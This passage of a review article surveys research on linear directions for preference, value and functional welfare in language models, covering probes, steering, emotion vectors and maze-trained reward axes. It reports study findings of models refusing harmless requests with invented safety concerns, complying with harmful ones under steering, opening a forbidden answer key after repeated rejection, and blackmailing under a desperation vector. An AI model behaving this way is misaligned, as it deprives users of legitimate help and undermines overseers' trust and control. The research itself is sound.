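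If the model had instead chosen the table over the story 70 times, its choices would have formed a circle. The best fit would then give all three tasks the same utility and predict 50% for every pair. A poor fit therefore suggests there may be no consistent ranking for a probe to find. For the largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle. Linear probes on these models' hidden states predicted the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

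Those choices had no consequences, since the models did not receive what they chose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models start work on whatever they chose. The models ranked types of question similarly, with a median rank correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models. They preferred explaining concepts to recommending products and avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome.

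Several of these models also strongly favoured options in one position. If a model always picks the first option, averaging its choices over both orders of the options makes it look indifferent. Wang and colleagues therefore fitted a constant for position alongside the utilities, which distinguishes position bias from indifference.

The form of the question can matter even more. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and repetitive work, using five kinds of prompt. For example, in one kind the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it gave the rate at which it would trade one for the other. Five models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis. The kind of prompt accounted for 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's ranking from another's, and the other 12.4% was consistent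 across all five kinds.

This was a small study from a research sprint, and many of its outcomes concern the model's own existence, so the figure may not carry over to everyday tasks. Still, the result means that a direction fitted to choices from one kind of prompt could fail to predict the answers to another kind.

### A probe trained on task choices

The most detailed search for a preference direction is the study by Gilg and colleagues, first released in May 2026 and revised in October. They used 6,000 tasks from five sources: real user requests, short instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and requests that set one value against another. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B had to choose one task from each pair and complete it. The researchers fitted a utility to every task. They trained their probe on 5,000 tasks, including 1,000 used to set the ridge penalty, and tested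 it on the remaining 1,000.

The probe is a ridge regression that predicts a task's utility from a single hidden state, recorded when the model is shown that task by itself. On Gemma this state came from the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message, and on Qwen from the last token of the prompt. The probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 on Gemma and 0.943 on Qwen. Since the probe reads one task at a time, it can't be detecting a comparison the model is making between tasks.

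The probe could still be recognising topics, because Gemma tends to choose mathematics and avoid harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues checked for this by testing the probe on topics left out of its training and comparing it with their text-encoder baseline. Probes on Gemma's and Qwen's hidden states predicted preferences better than the encoder did on familiar topics, and the gap widened on unseen ones. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier post from the same project, reports that the correlation for a previous version of the Gemma probe fell only from 0.86 to 0.82 on unseen topics.

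The post also reports that a probe on the base version of Gemma, before any post-training, predicted the chat model's utilities with a correlation of 0.63, and that the large text encoder did almost as well. A base model has no settled habit of choosing tasks as an assistant, so much of the signal must describe the task rather than the model's own preferences. The chat model's hidden states might predict its utilities better because they reflect its preferences, or just because they collect more information about the task at the end of the user's message. One reader of the post suggested testing whether a probe on one model's hidden states predicts that model's choices better than another model's, which would help distinguish these two explanations.

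More than one direction predicts Gemma's choices. When Gilg and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the model's hidden states and trained a new probe on the remainder, the new one did nearly as well on familiar kinds of task, but its accuracy collapsed on unseen topics. Unlike the original direction, which generalises, the later ones seem to combine facts about particular topics.

### Describing a task or evaluating it

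A descriptive representation encodes what a task is, for example that it is an algebra problem, while an evaluative one encodes how much the model favours the task and helps determine the model's choice. Both can predict utilities well as long as the model's preferences stay the same, so Gilg and colleagues changed those preferences while keeping the tasks fixed.

They did this with instructions such as "You hate cheese", followed by a mathematics problem about cheese. Across eight subjects, the change in the probe's score correlated at 0.86 with the change in how often Gemma chose the task. The correlation was 0.88 when the instruction expressed opposite attitudes to the subject and the type of task ("You love math; you find cheese tedious"). In a finer test, they rewrote one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that it expressed dislike of a subject instead of love for it. Out of 50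 tasks, the one on that subject showed the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

The instructions change the words in the prompt as well as the model's choices, so a probe that responded to "hate" near "cheese" would pass some of these tests. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed. Results from the mixed instructions are harder to explain by a response to particular words, because those instructions don't specify how much the cheese should count against the mathematics.

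A test with harmful requests gives stronger evidence. Gilg and colleagues paired about 500 of them with harmless rewrites, filled in replies, and compared the probe's scores. With Gemma as the default assistant, the harmful-minus-benign difference was −4.52. When they told Gemma to be Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, the difference became +1.15. The text encoder's difference stayed negative, so a good description of the text is not enough to produce the reversal.

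The reversal occurred only at the end of the reply on Gemma. The difference shrank towards zero without changing sign at the end of the user's message on Gemma and at both places on Qwen.

### Steering the choice

To test whether the direction influences Gemma's choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the model's hidden states at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other, at layer 23 of 62, for 150 pairs of tasks. At a strength of 6% of the average hidden state's length, the probability of choosing a given task moved from about 0.01 to 0.99, depending on which task had the direction added.

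Steering only one of the tasks changed the probability of choosing it by about 0.50. When both tasks were harmless, nearly all of this effect came from negative steering. Positive steering hardly made the default assistant more likely to choose a task.

The earlier post had reported a much weaker effect of about 17 percentage points, also with opposite pushes on the two tasks. The revised paper doesn't directly account for the difference, but the methods had changed in several ways:

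| | Earlier post | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 31 | 23 |
| Probe trained at | Token opening the model's turn | Token closing the user's turn |
| Strength | 3% | Up to 6% |
| Pairs | 300 borderline pairs | 150 pairs, balanced for harm |

The layer is probably the main reason. In a sweep over 20 layers, Gilg and colleagues found that steering worked in layers 17 to 26, peaked at 23 and collapsed above 35. Utilities are easiest to decode in layers 26 to 35, so the first attempt used a layer that was good for decoding but past the best one for steering. The choice of pairs may also have contributed. The post counted a pair as borderline if Gemma chose a given task between 20% and 80% of the time, averaged over both orders, which includes pairs where Gemma took whichever task came first.

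The figure of 0.99 is slightly inflated. Gilg and colleagues picked layer 23 using a separate set of 50 pairs, but 38 of the 150 test pairs share a task with that set, and they chose the 6% endpoint after seeing the results. The effect is large enough that it would remain if both problems were fixed.

The steering effect did not carry over to Qwen. Qwen's probe decoded utilities better than Gemma's, but steering moved the probability by only 0.06, and pushes up to 40 times as strong never moved it by more than 0.17. This was a pilot with ten pairs. Qwen-3.5-122B is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and steering along one direction tends to work less well on such models.

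To test whether Gemma uses the direction when it chooses, Gilg and colleagues removed it from the hidden state of every token. The model made the same choice in 98 to 99% of pairs, even when they removed the direction at layer 23. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75 to 97% the same. They suggest that the choice is spread over many directions, so Gemma can do without this one. They also acknowledge that removing any single direction out of 5,376 might be too small a change to matter, but the effect of removing random directions counts against that explanation.

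The random control may have disturbed the model more than the test did. Ablation changes a hidden state more when the removed direction overlaps with the large components that hidden states share across all texts. A random direction will overlap with these a little, while a direction found by ridge regression is unlikely to rely much on them, because they hardly vary.

Gilg and colleagues also looked for where the choice is stored, by patching in the end-of-turn token's hidden state from a run with the two tasks in the opposite order. This changed Gemma's choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. In a smaller follow-up the rate was 84%, and it fell to 31% when the receiving prompt contained two tasks unrelated to the original pair. They conclude that the token holds both the preferred position and the preferred task. Some of the effect survives a complete change of tasks, which is good evidence for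 position. The evidence for the task is weaker. Reversing the order moves the preferred task to the other position, so a signal for the task should work against a signal for the position. Losing the task signal should therefore make flips more common, but they became less common.

### The same direction under other characters

If a model represents preference in a single way, a probe trained on the default assistant should also work when the model plays another character. Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's utilities separately for six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and one named Damien Kross.

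A probe trained on the default assistant predicted Damien Kross's utilities with a correlation of +0.243 when applied to hidden states from prompts containing his description. His utilities correlate at −0.146 with the assistant's, so a probe that still tracked the assistant's preferences would have shown a weak negative correlation. The +0.243 correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variance. Across all 42 combinations of training and test character, the average correlation was about 0.44, and the probe always predicted the test character's utilities better than the training character's own utilities would have.

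Steering transferred more completely. The assistant's direction at layer 23 controlled choices under every character almost as well as under the default.

The probes' predictions also reflected much of the character they were trained on. Excluding the default assistant, they correlated at 0.43 on average with the utilities of the character Gemma was playing, and at 0.67 with those of the training character. A probe trained on the mathematician and applied to the slacker therefore predicts the mathematician's preferences better than the slacker's. Training on four characters instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71, presumably because it averages out some individual tastes.

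Details of the method can change the result. In the earlier post, the probe's predictions for Damien Kross correlated at −0.16 with his utilities. Gilg and colleagues described the representation as "largely shared across personas" in an earlier abstract, but in the October version they say only that some preference information transfers.

The change in wording seems right, particularly given the results when the character was trained into the weights. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist. The default assistant's probe scored −0.10 at predicting the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe scored +0.05 at predicting the assistant's, although each worked on its own model (0.94 and 0.71). The assistant's probe transferred better on Llama 3.1 8B, where it beat the comparison of utilities for all 11 fine-tuned characters, including a malicious one, but with the best layer chosen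 separately for each.

### Emotion vectors and hidden valence

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied preference using emotion vectors, which they built without any data on the model's choices. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the hidden states over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in neutral text.

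Sofroniew and colleagues then drew up 64 activities and asked the model which of two it would prefer, for every ordered pair. They converted the answers to Elo scores, the rating scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. In separate prompts, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and projected the hidden states at the activity's tokens onto the emotion vectors. The Elo scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the projection onto "blissful" and −0.74 with the projection onto "hostile".

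In the steering test, the researchers added an emotion vector at the tokens of half the activities and left the other half unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. These shifts would change a 50% chance of the model choosing an activity to about 77% or 15%, respectively. Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion had predicted preference before steering.

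These results show that the vectors causally influence the model's stated choices, since the model never had to carry out an activity. They are less informative about what the vectors represent. The activities range from kind to criminal, so any direction that separates pleasant descriptions from nasty ones would predict the scores. The added vector was also half the length of an average hidden state and was applied over several layers, and adding "hostile" to the words "write a poem" could change how the model interprets the activity. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors represent the emotion relevant to the current stretch of text rather than continuously tracking how the assistant feels. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports the same arrangement of emotions from negative to positive in two small open models, but doesn't address choices.

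Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, dealt with the problem of altered descriptions by using options without content. To get a vector for valence, or how positive or negative a state is, they took the difference in means between passages about states such as contentment and passages about states such as dread. A model then wrote, without steering, six short passages about each of two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Berg and Kaiser ran the finished text through the model again and added the vector only during the passages about one zone. They switched it off before asking the model where it wanted to continue.

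The visible text was identical in every condition. The only difference lay in the cache, the stored results for earlier tokens that attention draws on. Their measure was

log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

minus the same quantity without steering. It rose with the strength of the positive push and fell with a negative one in five of seven models, with no robust effect in Qwen3-32B or in Gemma-3-27B. When the question was which zone to avoid, the effect changed sign in those five, as it should if the vector makes a zone more attractive and not just more noticeable.

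In a further experiment, OLMo-2-32B could call a tool that removed an unexplained "adjustment" to its internals. It called the tool on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative push, 7% under pushes in random directions, and 4 to 5% under positive pushes. Berg and Kaiser do not conclude from any of these results that the model experiences anything.

The effect was small in OLMo's base model and after fine-tuning on examples, but close to full size after DPO. The valence vector barely changed across these stages, with cosines close to 1. DPO, which trains a model on preferences between replies, seems to have connected an existing representation to the model's choices.

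### Approval, compliance or preference

A direction fitted to a model's choices may represent something broader than preference. Gilg and colleagues' probe gives true statements higher scores than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations on facts that Gemma knows. Nobody had offered the model a choice between statements, so the probe might be measuring a general approval that covers both preferred tasks and true claims.

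Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue for such a common scale in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 175 value statements and took the first principal component of its hidden states. On statements about alphabetical order, projections onto this component correlated at 0.995 with projections onto an axis for truth. Steering along the first principal component changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative. It also changed the model's choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana".

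In most of these tasks, though, the model was about to answer yes or no, so the axis could represent the upcoming answer. Correlations near 1 are also easy to get when the statements fall into two tight groups. The steering results support Lu and colleagues better, but they are consistent with either a direction for approval or one for affirmative words.

Gilg and colleagues' results rule out approval by a fixed standard as an explanation. When Gemma played a compulsive liar, the difference between true and false statements reversed, from +1.9 to −1.84, much as the difference between harmful and harmless replies did when it played Damien Kross. They also argue that a direction for the general goodness of tasks could not explain why each probe's predictions still resemble the utilities of the character it was trained on, even after they control for those of the current character. This shows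 that the probes contain something more specific than general goodness, but it is the training character's preferences, which counts against the claim that the probes read the current character's preferences.

Alternatively, the direction may represent compliance with the prompt. A cruel reply complies with the description of Damien Kross, and a lie complies with the liar's instructions. Gilg and colleagues argue against this explanation, noting that the probe's training involved no character descriptions and that steering worked nearly as well when they moved the description to an earlier message. They also found that steering on a benign task made Damien Kross choose it over a harmful one, whereas a general push towards compliance should have favoured the harmful task whichever one they steered.

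The steering argument rules out only one version of the objection. The direction could still mark a task as the one the prompt calls for, since adding such a direction to the benign task's tokens would also make the model choose that task. Gilg and colleagues concede that they have not excluded every account based on instruction-following or on a task's prominence in the context.

The paper's best evidence that the direction doesn't represent compliance comes from steering the default assistant during ordinary requests. Positive steering raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65%, but also led it to turn down some work as beneath it. Negative steering made it refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. A direction for obedience would not produce disobedience under both positive and negative steering, so this one seems closer to willingness, or a favourable attitude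 to the task.

The remaining interpretation is favourability to whichever character the model is playing. This fits the Gemma results best and is close to Gilg and colleagues' claim about persona-dependent preferences. In their data, though, a character's likes and choices nearly always agree. A clerk who hates filing but always chooses it out of duty would separate the two. By the definition used here, a model playing the clerk prefers filing, because it reliably chooses it, but filing would score low on a direction for liking.

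Berg and Kaiser's experiments suggest that a valence direction, at least, need not represent a particular chooser's preference. They rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones. Steering the model on her visits moved its own choice about as much as steering it on its own visits had, and the ratio between the two effects ranged from 0.99 to 1.08 in three models. They also asked the model which zone Sam, who had never been to either, would choose. The prediction for Sam moved at least as much as the model's own choice. The vector evidently made the zone seem good for anyone, which is closer to general approval than to a preference of the model's own.

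## Directions for whether the model is succeeding

Once a model has chosen a task and started on it, it also becomes useful to judge whether the current approach will work. A model can be stuck on a proof it preferred to attempt, or making good progress on a table it would have preferred not to format, so a direction for progress might differ from a direction for preference.

### Value in reinforcement learning

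Reinforcement learning has a precise term for prospects of this kind. The value of a state s is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on if it keeps acting as it usually does:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is 1 for solving a problem, and γ is 1, the value is the probability of solving it. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time from a point halfway through, its value there is 0.7, and a weaker agent's value at the same point is lower.

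RE-Control trains a separate network to estimate value from hidden states. A language model might also contain such an estimate without being trained to produce one.

### The guessing game

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for this estimate in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They needed texts in which the chance of success changes at a known point, so they used a game. The player rewrites a paragraph to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash, and the user scores each attempt +1 or −1. The player gets up to five attempts at each paragraph, and the criterion stays the same throughout the game. Between the second and sixth paragraphs, the player works out the criterion and from then on succeeds on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these games in Qwen's style, covering 50 criteria, and Qwen read them rather than playing itself.

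To compute the axis, Jiang and colleagues used the first paragraph after the discovery in each game. They averaged the hidden states after the decisive token, which is the one that meets the criterion, and subtracted the average of those before it. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the decisive token is the dash. They then averaged these differences over all the games. A text's score is the average cosine between its hidden states and the axis. On 25 new criteria, the axis at layers 21 and 22 separated the tokens after the decisive one from those before it with an AUROC above 0.95.

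A direction that tracked only position in the paragraph would also pass that test, because tokens after the dash come later than tokens before it in both the old and new games. The player also has the criterion before it writes the paragraph, so its expected reward should be high from the first word, and the dash should raise it only a little. The axis could therefore represent "the requirement has been met" more than "this is going to succeed".

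Jiang and colleagues also applied the unembedding step to the axis and found that it promotes encouraging Chinese words, such as those for "go further" and "bonus points". But the two highest-ranked entries mean "other problems" and "omission", so the word list is weak evidence.

### Confidence in mathematics and code

Results outside the game are more informative, because position in a paragraph can't explain most of them. Qwen attempted 455 questions from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest. Jiang and colleagues then asked whether it thought its answer was correct and filled in "yes" or "no" as the reply. The projection was higher on "yes" than on "no". The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis doesn't simply track agreement. The projection on the ten tokens before the reply also distinguished questions on which Qwen usually said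 it was right from those on which it usually said it was wrong, with an AUROC above 0.75.

About 35% of 4,550 solutions contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "I made a mistake". These solutions had lower projections than the others at the same point in the text, and the projection dropped sharply just before the model changed course.

Jiang and colleagues took correct solutions to 225 programming problems and damaged them in four ways. The correct version usually scored higher. Shuffling the lines had the largest effect, with a gap of 1.05 standard deviations, followed by replacing variable names with single letters, at 0.69. Bugs and syntax errors had smaller effects. Jiang and colleagues point out that bugs leave the code looking much the same, which makes them harder to detect. But if the axis measured success, renaming variables should lower the score less than adding a bug, because the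 renamed program still works. The axis seems to respond partly to how normal the code looks.

Steering at layer 21 changed the same behaviours. A positive push made Qwen more likely to say that a partial solution would reach the right answer, and less likely to backtrack. Its programs became shorter, with fewer comments and fewer type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds). A negative push did the reverse, producing long programs with rambling comments. The axis therefore causally influences how confidently the model acts, which is different from making it more successful, since a model that stops checking its work also leaves its mistakes uncorrected.

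### Training on a favourite word

Jiang and colleagues tested whether preference training changes which replies the model represents as going well. They used DPO to train 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick one target word, such as "accordion", from lists of four or five. Training raised the share of trials in which the copies picked their target word from 27% to 88%. The researchers also filled in each option as the model's reply and measured its projection onto the axis. The target word had the highest projection in 21% of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The share rose for 44 of the 50 words.

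The training objective doesn't refer to the axis, so the rise is a side effect. The projection also rose in ordinary sentences, by about 24 times as much on the favourite word as on control words. Training against a word had a weaker effect. In ten model copies that learned to avoid a word, that word had the lowest projection in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%.

The trained copies pick the favourite word almost nine times in ten, but some other option has a higher projection on this axis in nearly two thirds of trials. These results don't fit well with the model choosing by this axis.

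The favourite word also affected unrelated work. Twenty of the copies solved the 225 programming problems while under instruction to use a particular word when naming things. Their code had fewer lines, comments and type hints when that word was their favourite, while control words made little difference. Copies that had learned to avoid a word wrote longer code when they had to use it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that using the favourite word makes the model more confident in its other work.

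A more mundane explanation is possible. If the training replies were single words, like those in the evaluation, the model may have learned to treat the favourite word as a cue for brevity and the avoided word as a cue against it. Training the model on long replies that contain favoured words would distinguish between the two explanations.

Other kinds of training also changed projections onto the axis. Fine-tuning on solutions from one benchmark raised the projection for correct answers to new questions from that benchmark, but not for a different set of mathematics problems. Across 57,432 real user requests, the post-trained Qwen's readings were highest before narrowly specified tasks, such as extracting a figure from a supplied text, and lowest before open-ended requests and politically sensitive ones, such as "is Taiwan China?". The base model showed no such pattern.

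Jiang and colleagues also built the axis for a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model that other researchers had trained to recognise evaluations by a fictional company. Prompts that mentioned the company scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than deployment prompts, whereas there was almost no difference before that training. The scores may be higher because the model associates evaluation with reward, or just because the requirements of an evaluation are clearer to it.

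### A maze of neutral symbols

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) rewarded language models for something meaningless and examined what changed inside them. They used reinforcement learning to train several models to move through a maze of emoji chosen to carry no emotional associations. In one version, reaching a ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index brought a penalty, and receipts marked the ordinary path.

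For each symbol, Han and colleagues averaged the hidden states for moves that led to it and subtracted the average for the other moves. This gave one vector for rewarded moves and one for punished moves. The two were nearly opposite, as one would expect if the models represented good and bad outcomes as the ends of a single scale.

Part of that result follows from how the vectors are calculated. With only two outcomes, the vectors would be exact opposites, which is why Han and colleagues included the neutral path. Even with three outcomes, the cosine tends to be negative. If the three averages form an equilateral triangle and the two subtracted outcomes are weighted equally, the cosine is exactly −0.5. A stricter version subtracts only the neutral path's average. An equilateral triangle would then give +0.5, but the vectors still pointed in nearly opposite directions.

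Outside the maze, steering with the punishment vector made the models describe themselves negatively, doubt their answers, backtrack excessively and refuse harmless requests. The reward vector had the opposite effects. The punishment vector promotes words for failure and impossibility, and it aligns with directions for negative emotions like those Sofroniew and colleagues extracted from Claude.

The axis also tracks success on real questions in mathematics and general knowledge. Projections onto the reward vector were higher when a model answered correctly, and projections onto the punishment vector were higher when it answered wrongly. This remained true among answers given with similar confidence, so the axis contains some information about correctness beyond the model's confidence.

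When Han and colleagues swapped the rewarded and punished symbols and trained again, the effects stayed with the reward, which suggests that they don't come from models associating rulers with nicer things than card indexes. They also applied the vectors from trained models to copies without maze training. Steering changed sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusal in those copies too, and the projections still tracked correct answers, though not outcomes in the maze. Maze training therefore seems to have drawn on a direction that the models already had. The effects largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, so a reward signal isn't essential.

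The maze results separate rewarded endings from punished ones, but that is not enough to identify a value function. A value function should also rise as the model approaches the ruler and be higher for routes with a larger total reward.

### The replication

Africa, in *functional-wellbeing*, repeated the maze experiment on three models. The original rewards were +20 for the good symbol, −10 for the bad one and −0.1 for each step. In the later layers, the cosine between the two vectors was −0.54 for Qwen3-4B, −0.86 for Qwen3-14B and +0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. Africa reports the original result as about −0.85. The early layers can't be used for this comparison, since the vectors there are strongly opposed in every model just because the two emoji are different tokens.

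A cosine of −0.54 is weak evidence by itself, because an equilateral triangle would give −0.5. The change during training is better evidence. In Qwen3-14B, the cosine fell from +0.15 after 100 training steps to −0.86 after 375.

Llama never mastered the maze, and Africa suggests that the axis appears only in models that master it. The three results fit this explanation, but Llama is also the only model from outside the Qwen family, so the difference could be due to the model itself rather than its failure to master the maze. Africa describes the comparison as in progress, with more models in training.

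### What "welfare" means here

Han and colleagues define functional welfare as an estimate of how well or badly a system is doing relative to its goals. They do not claim that the models experience anything.

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, object that even this limited use of the word makes low welfare too easy to attribute. A model that represents itself as failing might cheat, give up or carry on calmly, so the representation alone does little to predict its behaviour. They reserve the term for welfare-like behaviour and internal states that vary with the model's sense of its progress. Xiao and colleagues reject the measurement of AI welfare altogether, arguing that the same training shapes both the model and the indicators, with no outside check on either. Jhaveri and colleagues answer that functional welfare only has to predict behaviour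 and does not require a hidden feeling.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested that ability in Gemma-3-27B without steering, by rejecting its answers whatever their quality. On ordinary requests, four rejections raised a judge model's rating of Gemma's frustration from 0.33 to 4.58 out of 10, compared with matched conversations without rejection. A replicated version of the welfare axis also moved towards distress, as did probes for frustration and desperation and the model's answers to a mood questionnaire. But the measures showed the most distress in different situations. The welfare axis and the frustration probe peaked on ordinary requests, the questionnaire when a critical user kept changing the requirements, and the desperation probe in conversations with a user in crisis, who never rejected Gemma's answers. Jhaveri and colleagues think a family of related states explains this better than a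 single state.

After seven rejections, Gemma also broke rules more often, in 65% of trials instead of 49%. Almost all the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. Higher readings on the frustration and desperation probes predicted this behaviour, but the judge's rating of the text did not. Sofroniew and colleagues had raised Claude's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72% by steering with a "desperation" vector, but steering Gemma slightly along its desperation direction did not increase rule-breaking.

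Rejection also gives the model information. After seven honest attempts have failed, the answer key is one of the few options left, so a model with no representation of distress might open it too. In one trial, Gemma's explanation began "I have exhausted all logical approaches".

Attempts to train the reaction away suggest that some sensitivity to failure is useful. Jhaveri and colleagues gave several fine-tuned versions of Gemma the same conversation histories, and all broke fewer rules than the original. Most of this improvement also appeared after conversations without rejection. Only two kinds of training clearly reduced the extra rule-breaking that rejection caused, and both made the model worse at correcting errors. One of them, training towards a joyful character, cut the share of planted errors that Gemma caught from 40.5% to 24.5%.

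### Confidence and liking

A model might be confident because it likes what it is doing, or might prefer tasks on which it expects to do well. Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence that confidence and preference are separate. When they measured the axis on the user's list of options, DPO barely changed how often the favourite word had the highest projection (19.3% of lists before training and 20.2% after, across ten of the trained copies). In the model's reply, the figure rose from 24.1% to 35.9%.

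They also steered the untrained model by adding the value axis to one option in the prompt. This did not make Qwen choose that option more often; it did so about 38% of the time with almost no steering, and less often with strong steering in either direction. Gilg and colleagues had used the same kind of intervention, with their preference direction, to shift Gemma's choice of task almost completely. The simplest reading is that the value axis concerns how the assistant's reply is going, and an option in the user's message is not yet part of that reply.

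A second direction from the guessing game, which Jiang and colleagues call the boundary axis, behaved more like a preference. It contrasts the paragraph after the player's first +1 with the paragraph before that +1, in which the player had the right idea but no confirmation. After DPO, the favourite word more often had the highest projection on this axis, in both the prompt and the reply. Adding the axis to an option made Qwen choose that option 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis as a general sense of how good something is, or how likely it is to earn approval.

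The boundary axis fits the textbook definition of "value" at least as well, because expected reward should jump when the first +1 confirms the player's guess. The games may therefore have produced one direction for expected approval and another for having the current reply under control, and only the first seems to affect choice.

The case for separation is still weak. The boundary axis came from layer 19 and the main value axis from layer 21, so the layer may account for some of the difference. Layer 21 is also more than halfway through Qwen3-8B, past the range in which steering changed Gemma's choices. Gilg and colleagues' method barely moved the choices of a larger Qwen model. In addition, an example prompt from the DPO experiments asks for the item that "stands out", which may not be the one the model favours.

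The functional welfare axis seems closer than the value axis to the preference direction. Steering negatively along either the welfare axis or the preference direction made models refuse harmless requests, and both give higher readings for correct content. The welfare axis also aligns with emotion vectors, which predicted and shifted Claude's stated choices. But questions about whether the maze-trained models had come to like the rewarded symbol outside the maze gave no clear result. The two directions may also have different origins. *Functional welfare* studies training on rewards, whereas *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk on AI welfare, attributes Gilg's evaluative representations more to modelling characters than to reinforcement learning.

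### A direct comparison in one model

To settle this question, researchers would need to extract all these directions from the same model and test them on the same tasks. Ordinary tasks would not separate preference from success, because a model may mostly choose tasks it is good at. Researchers could first measure which tasks the model prefers, then accept or reject its answers at random on both preferred and non-preferred tasks. The table shows the readings to expect while the model works.

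| Situation | Preference direction | Success direction | One shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured task, answers accepted | High | High | High |
| Favoured task, answers rejected | High | Low | Middle |
| Unfavoured task, answers accepted | Low | High | Middle |
| Unfavoured task, answers rejected | Low | Low | Low |

If the model represents preference and success separately, the two directions should follow the second and third columns. If it represents only good and bad in general, both directions should follow the last column.

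Steering should then show the same split. Adding the preference direction to an option should change the model's choice but not how much it backtracks, and adding the success direction should change backtracking but not the choice. Researchers would need to test each direction in both the prompt and the reply, because otherwise the result could be due to where the direction was added. They would also need to search for the best layer for each direction separately, and match the steering strengths as Sadeghi and Becker did.

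To tell whether the preference and success directions are distinct, the correlation between their readings on the four situations would be more useful than their cosine, because the truth directions showed that a low cosine is not enough. If the correlation is moderate, researchers could remove the shared component from each direction and repeat the steering. This would test whether the rest of the preference direction still changes choices and whether the rest of the success direction still changes backtracking.

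## Regularising hidden states to preserve pretrained features

Developers can constrain a language model's hidden states during training by adding a term to the loss. One reason to do this is that training on a limited set of human choices might otherwise damage useful features the model learned in pretraining.

### Feature distortion

A reward model's output head, the vector w in r = w·h, usually starts out random, while the layers below it have learned from a huge amount of text. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studied the same situation in image classifiers. It compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts the head and all the layers together, with training only the head on frozen features. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on new images from the same source as the training data (85.1% versus 82.9%).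 It was less accurate on ten out-of-distribution test sets (59.3% versus 66.2%), such as photographs when the training images were sketches.

Kumar and colleagues call the cause feature distortion. They proved that it occurs in a two-layer linear network even with infinitely small training steps, so it doesn't require the random head to send large gradients into the network early in training and overwrite useful features.

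For example, suppose a network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the head and b₁ and b₂ are pretrained weights, both equal to 1. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the pretrained weights can stay as they are and v only has to become 2. In every training example, x₂ happens to be zero. Training the head alone gives v = 2, which is correct for all inputs. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 raises v and b₁ together and stops when their product is 2, at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always zero in training. For the new input (0, 1), the network returns about 1.25 instead of 2.

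If v had started at 2, the error would have been zero and training would have changed nothing. That suggests training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model. This method averaged 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% on out-of-distribution ones, the best average on both. On one dataset, it also moved the features less than a tenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images only about 13% further than those of out-of-distribution images, so the unevenness that the theory predicts was present but small.

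The result did not hold with features from an older pretraining method. In that case, full fine-tuning scored 71% on out-of-distribution images, compared with 66% for a frozen network. Full fine-tuning also did better when the new images closely resembled the training images.

### The Generalizable Reward Model

The first full test of this idea on human preference data was the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), which Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. GRM keeps the language model's original output head and adds a reward head beside it. Both heads read the same hidden states. The reward head learns from raters' choices while the language head continues to learn to produce text, and the total loss is

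L_total = (1 − α)L_reward + αL_reg

L_reward is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and L_reg is a text-generation loss. The weight α is 0.01 by default. Some values between 0 and 0.1 gave better performance on new data than either 0 or 0.1.

Yang and colleagues tried three forms of L_reg. Write A for the chosen reply, B for the rejected one, π for the probabilities from the language head, and π₀ for those of the starting model:

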